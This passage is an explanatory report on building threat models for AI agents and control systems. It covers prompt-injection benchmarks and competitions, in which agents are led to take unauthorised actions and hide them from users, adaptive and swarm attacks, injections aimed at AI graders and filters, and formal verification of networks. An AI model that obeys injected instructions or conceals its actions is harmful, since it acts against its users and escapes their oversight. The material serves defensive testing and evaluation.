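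Edit distance is the closest equivalent to a norm for text. It counts the characters someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Changing one digit of the account number on an invoice is an edit distance of 1 and can send the whole payment to a thief, while adding 1,000 words of small print is a far larger edit and may have no effect. There may also be no original text to measure from, as with spam.

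Injected instructions can go unnoticed whether or not they are visible. White text on a white page is invisible to people but legible to software that reads the page's code, and plain black text in an attachment that nobody opens is just as well hidden. Hofer and colleagues show two injections that each made the same small model send an unauthorised email. One surrounds the instruction with meaningless fragments, and the other reads like an order from an administrator. A person would probably question both, but the text was in a calendar entry, and the user had asked the agent to read the calendar for them.

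Some tests can reasonably allow only small edits to the input. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) study driving models that accept text commands. They allow only changed capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters that preserve a command's meaning. Speech recognition and other language software can introduce similar errors, so this limit suits tests of how a car copes with garbled commands. But such tests would greatly underestimate the threat from an attacker who could write the command.

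### Access and permissions

A better threat model for an agent states the limits on what the attacker can write, what reaches the model, and what the agent can do. For example, a company's agent might read invoices from a mailbox and pay them.

| Limit | Question to answer | Possible answer for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | What can the attacker write to? | The mailbox, but not the supplier database |
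| Fields | Which parts reach the model? | The message and any attachment |
| Amount | How much text can the attacker supply? | Ten pages per message |
| Timing | When does the text arrive, and can the attacker react to the agent? | Before the task starts; the attacker may send more later |
| Knowledge | What does the attacker know about the task and the agent? | Supplier names, but not the developer's instructions |
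| Permissions | What can the agent do without approval? | Pay known suppliers up to $500, ten times a day |

The controls in the last row limit the damage even if the injection works perfectly. The agent can't pay out more than $5,000 a day, and the attacker has to control a known supplier's account to receive any of it. These limits hold only if ordinary software enforces them, because an injection could override a sentence in the agent's instructions that forbids large payments.

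The sources in *LivePI* (2026) include emails, group chats, local files, web pages, software repositories and the responses of other programs. A company may trust its own repository but accept comments on it from anyone.

An attacker can do more with some fields in a tool's result than with others. If a price field accepts only numbers, a hotel can enter a false price but not an instruction, whereas a field for guest reviews can hold a whole paragraph of instructions. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes extracting the data from a tool's result before the agent uses it, which limits what an attacker can pass to the agent without any need to judge which texts look suspicious.

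The amount of text an attacker controls and its position can also affect whether an attack succeeds. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in simulated workplaces. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the simulation of Slack, a messaging service, possibly because the attacker controlled a large share of what the tools returned. Injected instructions worked best near the end of a tool's result. *AgentDojo* suggests that future tests limit the length or format of injections to represent real attackers better.

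Delaying an attack can defeat a defence that treats each task separately. An attacker might inject an instruction for the agent to wait until the user requests a task that requires the tools the attacker needs. A threat model should therefore specify whether the agent keeps its memory between tasks.

Hofer and colleagues separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the task. An attacker may have a model's parameters without knowing what the user will ask, or know the exact request without having access to the model's internals. Wrong guesses can make an attack less likely to succeed. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, a generic injection against GPT-4o succeeded 45.8% of the time. Using the correct names for the user and the model raised the rate to 47.7%, while getting either name wrong lowered it to about 23%.

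### Actions, disclosures and corrupted tasks

An attack succeeds if the agent completes an unauthorised action, discloses data to someone who shouldn't have it, or gets the user's task wrong in the way the attacker wanted.

Whether an action is authorised depends on who approved it. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that manage computer networks will run a tool when the only authorisation appears in untrusted text. A log entry recording an engineer's approval of a restart does not prove the approval if an attacker can write to the log.

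A corrupted task is harder to detect because the agent may use only the tools it should. Suppose a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one listing instructs the agent to choose that hotel. An agent that obeys still reads the listings and recommends a hotel, as the user asked. To recognise the attack, a tester has to know what the agent would have recommended without the injected text.

An agent's output is not reliable evidence of whether an attack succeeded. The agent may promise to send a file but use an address that doesn't exist, or it may send the file and never mention it. In one of their attacks, Hofer and colleagues search for text that makes the model start by agreeing to the attacker's request, because this is easier to optimise than an exact command. They count the attack as successful only if the simulated mailbox or bank account has changed.

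Teymoorianfard and colleagues found a similar mismatch between reasoning and action in driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. When the researchers garbled the models' commands, the car's path changed in up to 72% of simulated drives and the meaning of the reasoning changed in up to 62%, but the two changes were only weakly correlated. Software that monitored only the reasoning would raise false alarms when the reasoning changed but the driving didn't, and would miss large deviations that left the reasoning almost unchanged.

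### Attack success and useful work

An agent that refuses every request is immune to injection and useless. AgentDojo, which has become an established benchmark, therefore measures both attack success and task performance. It contains 97 user tasks across four simulated settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel). Combining each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security tests. Ordinary code inspects the state of the simulation afterwards and reports three rates:

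- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks;
- utility under attack, the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success, the share in which the attacker's goal is met.

In the 2024 results, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign of incompetence. Most models' completion rates for user tasks also fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. Some of those failures would satisfy an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent's work.

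One defence had the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted content, then blocked all other tools. For example, a model asked to summarise a user's emails needs a tool that reads mail but not one that sends it. The defence cut the success rate of targeted attacks against GPT-4o to 7.5%. In 17% of the tests, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack, so the defence couldn't help. If about half of the attacks in those tests succeeded and all attacks in the other tests failed, the overall success rate would be about 8%, close to the measured rate. The defence seems to have worked by restricting the model's tools, without making the model any better at recognising a prompt injection.

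### Attackers who adapt

The low attack success rates that defenders report on AgentDojo often come from testing a fixed list of injections. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence, or feedback from it, to find an injection that gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Against two defences that emphasise the user's request, AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept revising its text succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed injections to 96% with adaptive ones.

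Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their results refute claims of robustness but don't show how often a criminal with a small budget would succeed.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition with an unusually explicit threat model. The attacker controlled a fixed part of one email, file, web page or other source. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for, but couldn't respond to what the agent did next. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

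In most of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user. An attacker doesn't need concealment when nobody reads the reply, so the published rates are too low for that case. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and concealed it in roughly half of those. The published figures imply a rate of about 2% for Claude Opus 4.5 when concealment isn't required. Without that requirement, Gemini's rate is about eight times Claude's, instead of seventeen times.

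Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind because the participants knew so much. But the rates may not be an upper bound, both because of the concealment requirement and because they average over participants of very different skill. The best attackers would do better than the average.

The strongest recent test uses software agents as attackers instead of human participants. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, ran 16 attacking agents at once, in teams that shared notes and their best attempts. Each agent could test 20 injections per scenario, for a total of up to 320. In each of 100 scenarios, the attackers tried to make a model take a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutor. Because the actions were harmless,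 the test separates whether a model obeys instructions from the wrong source from whether it recognises harm.

The most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of the scenarios for 150 attempts and 66% for all 320. Three leading models with publicly available parameters each withstood 1%. Argon was also the attacker in these tests. Weaker Gemini models attacking Argon broke none or almost none of the scenarios within 150 attempts. A threat model should therefore specify which model the attacker can use, and it will need updating when a better attacking model comes out.

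Kurakin and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, so they had little incentive to exaggerate Argon's weakness. But they switched off the protections Google adds around its models, and their test used a harmless goal, which gives a model less reason to refuse. In a smaller test of an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, they left those protections on, and an attacker with 25 attempts succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

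Their measure of success also doesn't require a completed action. It examines the first command after the injection and compares text values by which characters they contain, ignoring order. An account number stored as text would therefore match even if its digits were shuffled, though the payment would fail or go to the wrong place.

### Developers' own figures

AI companies publish system cards that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and some of these cards now include tests of prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card for Claude Opus 5. Attacks on the model succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Attacks on the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.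 According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and British and American government institutes.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives higher figures for an older model, based on Gray Swan's tests with "very strong" attacks. SuperAlign, a weaker source because it is an unsigned blog, repeats Anthropic's results for what appears to be Opus 4.6. Those results come from tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker.

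| Model | Attack | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition participants, who usually had to conceal the attack | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | Shade | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Shade | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Set of 1,130 attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
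| Gemini 4 Argon | Swarm of agents, harmless goals | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% |

These rows can't be used to rank the models, because almost everything else differs between them. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 was about nine times as likely to succeed in one of its two rows as in the other. For Opus 4.6, the agent's task mattered most. The model resisted every attack while writing code, but when it was operating a screen, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, and still succeeded 57.1% of the time with Anthropic's additional safeguards. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models on two routes of attack with identical scoring, to check whether comparisons made on one route hold on the other. A company that plans to give its agent a new source of input should make the same check.

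The Opus 5 figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who studies it if the benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks, as TechFeed's description suggests. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models also score below 1% on attacks collected in Gray Swan's competition, yet their swarm still succeeded in a third of its scenarios against Argon. Some of that difference must come from the harmless goals.

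The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result from the same card, with no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Browser agents that read thousands of pages a day could meet many attacks, and some could succeed at that rate, so the "may" in the headline is appropriate.

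### Models as filters and graders

Some automated systems use a language model to score or label content, and other software acts on the result. For example, a filter may block a request, or a grader may decide which job applications go forward. An attacker doesn't need to make the model misuse a tool, because changing that score or label is enough to change what the software does.

Kurakin and colleagues mention authors who put instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. Suppose a conference's software forwards every paper that scores at least 7. An injection that raises a score from 6.9 to 7 gets the paper forwarded, but one that raises it from 3 to 6 does not, even though it changes the score much more. The threat model should therefore count the papers forwarded only because of an injection, rather than measure the average change in score.

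Removing tools does not protect such a grader. Its designers can restrict what it reads, or limit what a score can trigger without other evidence. They can also use ordinary code instead of a grader to check any facts that code can check. AgentDojo judges its tests with code because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model grading it. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated graders can be unreliable, and they checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring.

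Filters that look for injections have the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues tested four, giving the attacker each filter's verdict and confidence score. Their search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

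*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. A check in the application's code, which examined each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the forbidden output is known in advance, like a stored password, but no simple rule can recognise a dishonest hotel recommendation.

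An attacker may also want a filter to block harmless requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (August 2026) tested this attack on four filters that judge an image together with the user's request. The attacker knows the filter's parameters but not what users will ask. To make the attack work with any request, the researchers altered each harmless picture so that the filter's internal representation of it resembled those of many unsafe pictures.

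When the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range (an $\ell_\infty$ limit), the filters wrongly flagged the pictures 70% to 81% of the time across realistic requests, such as editing or describing them. Doubling the limit raised the rate to between 76% and 86%. The unaltered pictures almost never caused a refusal. The attacker could also choose which violation the filters reported, such as violent crime, and succeeded about 80% of the time.

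Images designed for one filter fooled the others less than 4% of the time. The study presents this as an advantage for a competitor who wants to disrupt a rival's service but not their own. It also seriously limits the attack, because the attacker needs the parameters of the service's filter, or a close copy. Compressing the images reduced the success rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61%, so routine processing would not remove the threat.

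The study is right to require that changes to the pictures be imperceptible, because the attack depends on people passing them on. But its evidence that people would notice nothing consists of sample images and a computed similarity score. The researchers did not ask anyone to look for the changes, and their default budget of 16/255 is twice the level that *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* describes as possibly too easy to notice. The attack may not need such a strict limit. People often share blurred and badly compressed pictures, so the attacker only has to avoid changes that would stop someone from reposting the image.

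## Stating and proving a threat model formally

Tests can find attacks that work, but they can't show that none remain. A proof can, if the system is simple enough to describe mathematically and the threat model has this form:

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\;\; \forall \delta \in F(x_0)\cap B(x_0):\qquad \tau(x_0,\delta) \models \varphi$$

In words, for every starting state $x_0$ in the set $X_0$ and every attack $\delta$ that is both feasible ($F$) and within budget ($B$), the resulting run $\tau$ must satisfy the property $\varphi$. The attack $\delta$ covers the attacker's actions over the whole run, not just one changed input. A single permitted attack that breaks the property makes the statement false.

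| Part | What it must specify | Example: a car that brakes for an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states $X_0$ | Every situation the claim covers | Dry road, speed of 10 m/s, stationary obstacle at least 30 m ahead |
| System model $\tau$ | How the software and the machine respond, including delays | Brakes act after 0.5 s and slow the car by 5 m/s² |
| Feasible actions $F$ | What the attacker can write to, and when | The distance sensor at any time, but not the speed sensor |
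| Budget $B$ | A limit with a unit | Readings less than 5 m too long |
| Property $\varphi$ | A measurable condition and the period it covers | Distance stays above zero until the car stops |

The formula does not include the attacker's knowledge. A claim about every permitted action covers an attacker who knows the whole system and also an ignorant one who guesses right. That makes it too strict for defences that rely on chance. A lidar that varies its pulses at random would fail, because some sequence of attack pulses always matches. For such a defence, the claim has to limit the probability that an attack succeeds and state what the attacker knows when choosing each action.

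### Working backwards from a requirement

The earlier sections mostly derived budgets from what attackers can do. A defender can also start from the requirement and calculate how large an error would break it.

A car at speed $v$ travels $vt_d$ during a delay of $t_d$ seconds, then $v^2/2b$ while braking at a deceleration of $b$. To stop, it needs

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres to stop. Suppose the car brakes when its sensor reads 20 metres. If the attacker makes the sensor read $e$ metres too far, the obstacle is really $20-e$ metres away at that moment. The car can therefore tolerate an over-reading of up to 5 metres. At exactly 5 metres, it stops just as it touches the obstacle.

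| Speed | Braking | Distance needed | Tolerable over-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 5 m/s² | 10.4 m | 9.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 15.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 12 m/s | 5 m/s² | 20.4 m | None |
| 10 m/s | 3 m/s² | 21.7 m | None |

On a slippery road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the car hits the obstacle even with correct sensor readings. The budget therefore depends on the state, and no single positive number works for all four rows. The defender can restrict the claim to slower cars and dry roads, or redesign the car to brake earlier at higher speeds.

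Changing the design gives the attacker another target, the speed sensor. Suppose the car now brakes at its calculated stopping distance plus 5 metres. If an attacker makes the sensor read 10 m/s when the car is travelling at 12 m/s, the car starts braking 20 metres away, which is 0.4 metres too late to stop in time. The threat model must therefore set a budget for the speed sensor too.

The delay between sensor readings also reduces the margin. If the sensor reports ten times a second, a car at 10 m/s can travel another metre before the next reading, which leaves a tolerance of 4 metres.

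None of this limits what an attacker can do. One simulated attack on OpenPilot, described earlier, changed the estimated distance by up to 38 metres. The 5 metres is a target for the car's other protections, which have to catch any larger error before the car needs to brake.

### Attacks on what the system observes

A false reading changes what the car does but not where the obstacle is. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalises this kind of attack for agents that choose actions in sequence.

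The state-adversarial model extends a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In state $s$, the agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. The system then moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $R$. The state-adversarial model adds an attacker who replaces the observation $s$ with any $\hat{s}$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as all positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat{s}$, but the next state still depends on the true state $s$.

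If the agent's rule $\pi$ is fixed, its worst-case total reward from each state satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat{s})\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. To solve this, software starts with any guess for $V$, calculates the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues prove that the values converge to the true worst case. If a crash ends the run with a reward of −1 and everything else earns 0, the result is, apart from the discounting, minus the highest crash probability the attacker can cause.

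Designing a good agent is harder than evaluating one. In a three-state example, the rule that works best without an attacker earns no reward under attack, because false observations always lead it to the wrong action, while an agent that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some. Zhang and colleagues also show that there may be no rule that is best in every state, because protecting one state can mean doing worse in another.

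They do prove a limit on the damage:

$$\text{largest loss} \le 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. $D$ is the most that a permitted false observation can change the agent's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the bound is about 19,800 times $D$. But total reward lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200, and the bound is informative only if $D$ is below about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues use the bound to justify training agents to keep $D$ small, which is a better use for it than as a safety guarantee.

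The set $B(s)$ limits each observation separately. Expressing a limit on a whole sequence, such as the divergence limits used for stealthy attacks, would require the state to record how much of that limit the attacker has already used.

This framework also excludes attackers who change the world itself. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes it from the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the true state but the transition probabilities take their worst-case values. The state-adversarial model covers a false speed reading, for example, but oil on the road requires the robust model.

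### Checking a network by itself

Neural-network verification determines whether any input in a given set can produce a forbidden output. For a network that controls a car's brakes, the set might contain every false reading that the threat model allows an attacker to create, and the forbidden output would be "keep driving".

Testing inputs one at a time would never finish, so the software works with ranges. Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output

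$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

where ReLU is a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

Each ReLU can output anything from 0 to 1, so adding the two ranges gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. One remedy is to split the input range at zero. In each half, one term is always zero, so $y$ is at most 1 and the property holds. Verification researchers call this branch and bound.

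Another remedy is to bound each term by a straight line in $x$. Between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without a split. The best current tools pass such linear bounds through the network layer by layer and split only when the result is inconclusive.

A verifier can prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time. It often runs out of time because each split can double the number of cases.

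### What verifiers can now handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on equal-cost hardware. The contest had 30 sets of problems and has grown since *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which reported eight teams and 25 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

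The table gives the best result on some of the sets.

| Task | Parameters in each network | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice follows a stated rule | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold for every state in a bounded region | 12 of 12 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays in range or moves in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
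| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | The image matches the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | The label survives a slight camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| Photograph classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu problems once took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of 116 seconds each.

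The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The networks with up to 68 million parameters have only five inputs that can vary, while the photographs have 3,072. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the photograph problems, had also removed the easiest ones. The width of the input range probably also matters. In the object-recognition set, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the 99 solved problems provide little evidence about a camera that an attacker can push.

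On the hardest image set with published results, the winner solved 38 of 60 problems. That rate is not typical, because the set deliberately includes problems that α,β-CROWN could not solve in 1,000 seconds. The set comes from 60,000 problems, about 5% of which had timed out.

The tools can also check more kinds of property than before. A new specification language can describe several networks, or several uses of one network, in a single property. This helps with claims that compare two inputs, such as "a larger input never produces a smaller output".

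All of these problems are much simpler than verifying a language-model agent. One set covers vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, but its networks have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Some of the image-generation networks also contain transformers and are much larger, but only five of their inputs can vary.

### Following a controller through time

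Reachability analysis follows all possible runs of a closed loop together, because a correct command at each moment doesn't guarantee a safe run. It starts with the set of all possible initial states and calculates every command the network could give in them. It then moves the set forward by one control period and repeats. At each step it enlarges the set enough to cover its approximation errors. If the enlarged set never touches the unsafe region, no run does.

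Suppose a vehicle is up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller subtracts half of the deviation that the sensor reports. An attacker can falsify the reading by up to 0.1 metres. If $x$ is the true deviation and $e$ the false part, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.5(x_t+e_t)=0.5x_t-0.5e_t$$

The deviation is at most 0.55 metres after one step and at most about 0.101 metres after ten. It never grows again.

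A careless analysis would treat the deviation and the command as independent. Since the deviation is at most 1 and the command at most 0.55, it would allow their sum to reach 1.55, which gives a limit of 63 metres after ten steps. This limit is valid but useless, because it includes runs in which the controller steers the wrong way. Much of the work in reachability tools goes into describing sets so as to preserve the dependence between variables.

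In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) apply four tools to 12 control problems. In one, a car is following another at about 30 m/s when the leader suddenly slows. The property to prove is that, for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. The tool CORA proved this in 3.2 seconds for a controller with five layers of 20 neurons, across a range of starting positions and speeds.

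CORA proved the property in 14 of the 23 problem versions it attempted, found violations in seven and left two undecided. In one undecided case, a spacecraft docking, the simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set of reachable states grew too large to be useful. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers only 40% of the intended range in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the starting set by volume.

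Training a controller on sets of uncertain states can make it easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to prove that a robot with an ordinary controller would avoid an obstacle and reach its goal, but only 2.3 seconds when the controller had been trained this way.

These networks are much smaller than the largest ones in the other competition, and the problems include no attacker who falsifies sensor readings. To prove a threat model, the defender would have to add the false readings as another set, like $e$ in the example, which would make the calculated set larger and the proof harder.

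### Attackers who change probabilities

Some requirements can only hold with a certain probability. A radio protocol, for example, can't guarantee that a message will arrive in time, only make it likely. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) models such systems as Markov chains, which are sets of states with a probability for each move between them.

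The defender first uses a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability that a run satisfies the property. The attacker may then change chosen probabilities by up to $\varepsilon$, as long as the probabilities of leaving each state still add up to 1. The system $C$ is robust if, for every altered system $C'$ in the permitted set,

$$\Pr(\varphi \text{ in } C') \ge \Pr(\varphi \text{ in } C)-\kappa$$

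where $\kappa$ is the largest drop the defender will accept.

Suppose each attempt to send a message succeeds with probability 0.8, and the sender retries after each failure. The probability of delivery within three attempts is $1-0.2^3=0.992$. An attacker who can change each probability by 0.1 lowers the success rate to 0.7, and the probability of delivery falls to $1-0.3^3=0.973$.

A stronger attacker can also add moves that the original system didn't have. In a similar example from Oakley and colleagues, the attacker fakes an acknowledgement, so the sender stops trying although the message never arrived. If each attempt now succeeds with probability 0.7, gets a fake acknowledgement with probability 0.1 and leads to a retry with probability 0.2, the probability of delivery is

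$$0.7\,(1+0.2+0.2^2)=0.868$$

If the acceptable drop is 0.05, the protocol is robust against the first attacker but not the second, although both have $\varepsilon=0.1$. A threat model for such a system has to specify whether the attacker can create new moves.

The budget also has to match the attacker's access. If one false reading makes an agent switch actions, some probabilities may jump from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.1 would exclude that attack, however small the change to the reading.

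### Searching with a score

Complete driving software is too complex for most proof methods, but engineers can simulate it and search for violations. They write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", and then convert it into a score. For "distance stays above zero", the score of a run is the smallest distance that occurs in it:

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le T} d(t)$$

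A positive score means the car kept clear, and a negative one means it violated the requirement. "Eventually" uses the maximum over time instead of the minimum. When two requirements must both hold, the combined score is the lower of their two scores.

For the braking car at 10 m/s, over-readings of 0, 2, 4 and 6 metres give scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1, if the simulator lets the car pass through the obstacle. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for the first three, but the score falls as larger over-readings bring the car closer to a crash. An optimiser can therefore use the score to guide its search. It simulates an attack, calculates the score and adjusts the attack to lower the score, repeating until the score falls below zero or time runs out.

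The score has to reflect an attack's partial progress. The Apollo tracker described earlier drops a stop sign only after six misses in a row, so an attack that causes five may score no better than one that causes none. A score that also counted consecutive misses would guide the search better. The score also depends on units. If one requirement has 3 metres to spare and another has 0.5 seconds, the lower number is 0.5, and the search may concentrate on time only because of the choice of units.

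### Why a failed search is not a proof

A violation found by search, once confirmed, proves that the property being checked does not hold. CORA, for example, starts with random simulations and then checks any violating run by reachability analysis, because simulation has numerical errors. If a search finds no violation, one may still exist.

SobolBox, a competitor in the neural-network contest, samples a network's outputs, looks for extreme values and declares the network safe if none of them violates the property being checked. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". It answered all 60 problems about steering an aircraft on a taxiway correctly, but received two penalties for wrong answers on the 21 image-generation problems. The published counts suggest that it declared two networks safe for which other tools found counterexamples.

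Work described as verification can also depend on a search. Oakley and colleagues look for the worst attack with an optimiser that improves a candidate step by step. They note that the problem is generally non-convex, so the optimiser can stop at an attack that is worse than similar attacks but not the worst overall. Any attack it finds is valid within the model, but failing to find a worse one does not prove that none exists. They also show that, for some attackers and properties, the question reduces to an established model-checking problem, which would allow a proof.

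Even a tool designed to produce proofs can have bugs. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one and the second-placed tool gave none, although its developers had an AI system write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually output a proof that other software can check. That would be a big improvement, because users would no longer have to trust the verifier's own code.

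Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so an output proved to be just within the limit may fall outside it in practice.

### Correct proofs about the wrong system

A correct proof can still fail to protect anything, because it covers only the system model and the set of attackers specified in the formula.

VerticalCAS, one of the control problems, advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. The two aircraft start about 130 feet apart in altitude and must stay more than 100 feet apart for ten seconds. The pilot can follow most advice with any of several accelerations. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA proved the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Both cases used the same networks, starting states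 and property.

CORA proved the system safe at −19.5 feet per second under both assumptions. This proof still doesn't cover every pilot, because the worst choice over one second may not be the worst over ten seconds.

The attacker set can also include inputs that no attacker could produce while omitting some that an attacker could. One set of problems in the neural-network contest concerns small classifiers that screen sentences, for example to detect medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw a box around the resulting points and verify that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But many points in the box may match no sentence, and an attacker may find a rewording that lands outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

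Substituting a simpler model for part of the system also limits what a proof covers. In the taxiway problems, the controller reads images from a trained generator with two adjustable inputs for the surroundings. The 59 proofs therefore cover only images that this generator can produce, which might not include a painted mark on the taxiway. In another set, tools proved 68 claims about the stability of a small drone, using a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion in place of its real dynamics. If the approximation is poor in some region, the real drone may be unstable there.

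Timing can differ too. One of the four reachability tools, immrax, treats each controller as reacting continuously, although most of the problems specify updates at fixed intervals. For the braking car, the same simplification would leave out the metre the car can travel between readings.

A defender can check some of these assumptions while the system runs. If the proof requires braking of at least 5 m/s², the car can estimate the road's grip and slow down when the grip is too low for that. The defender has to test on the running system whether the estimate is reliable and whether the attacker can falsify it.

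## Testing a system against its threat model

When a proof is not feasible, a defender can attack the running system and record what happens. The result depends on the defender's skill as well as on the system.

### The rules and the starting inputs

The tester should set the threat model, including the definition of success, before the first run. Otherwise it is tempting to shrink the attacker's budget after an attack succeeds, or to leave an inconvenient kind of failure out of the count.

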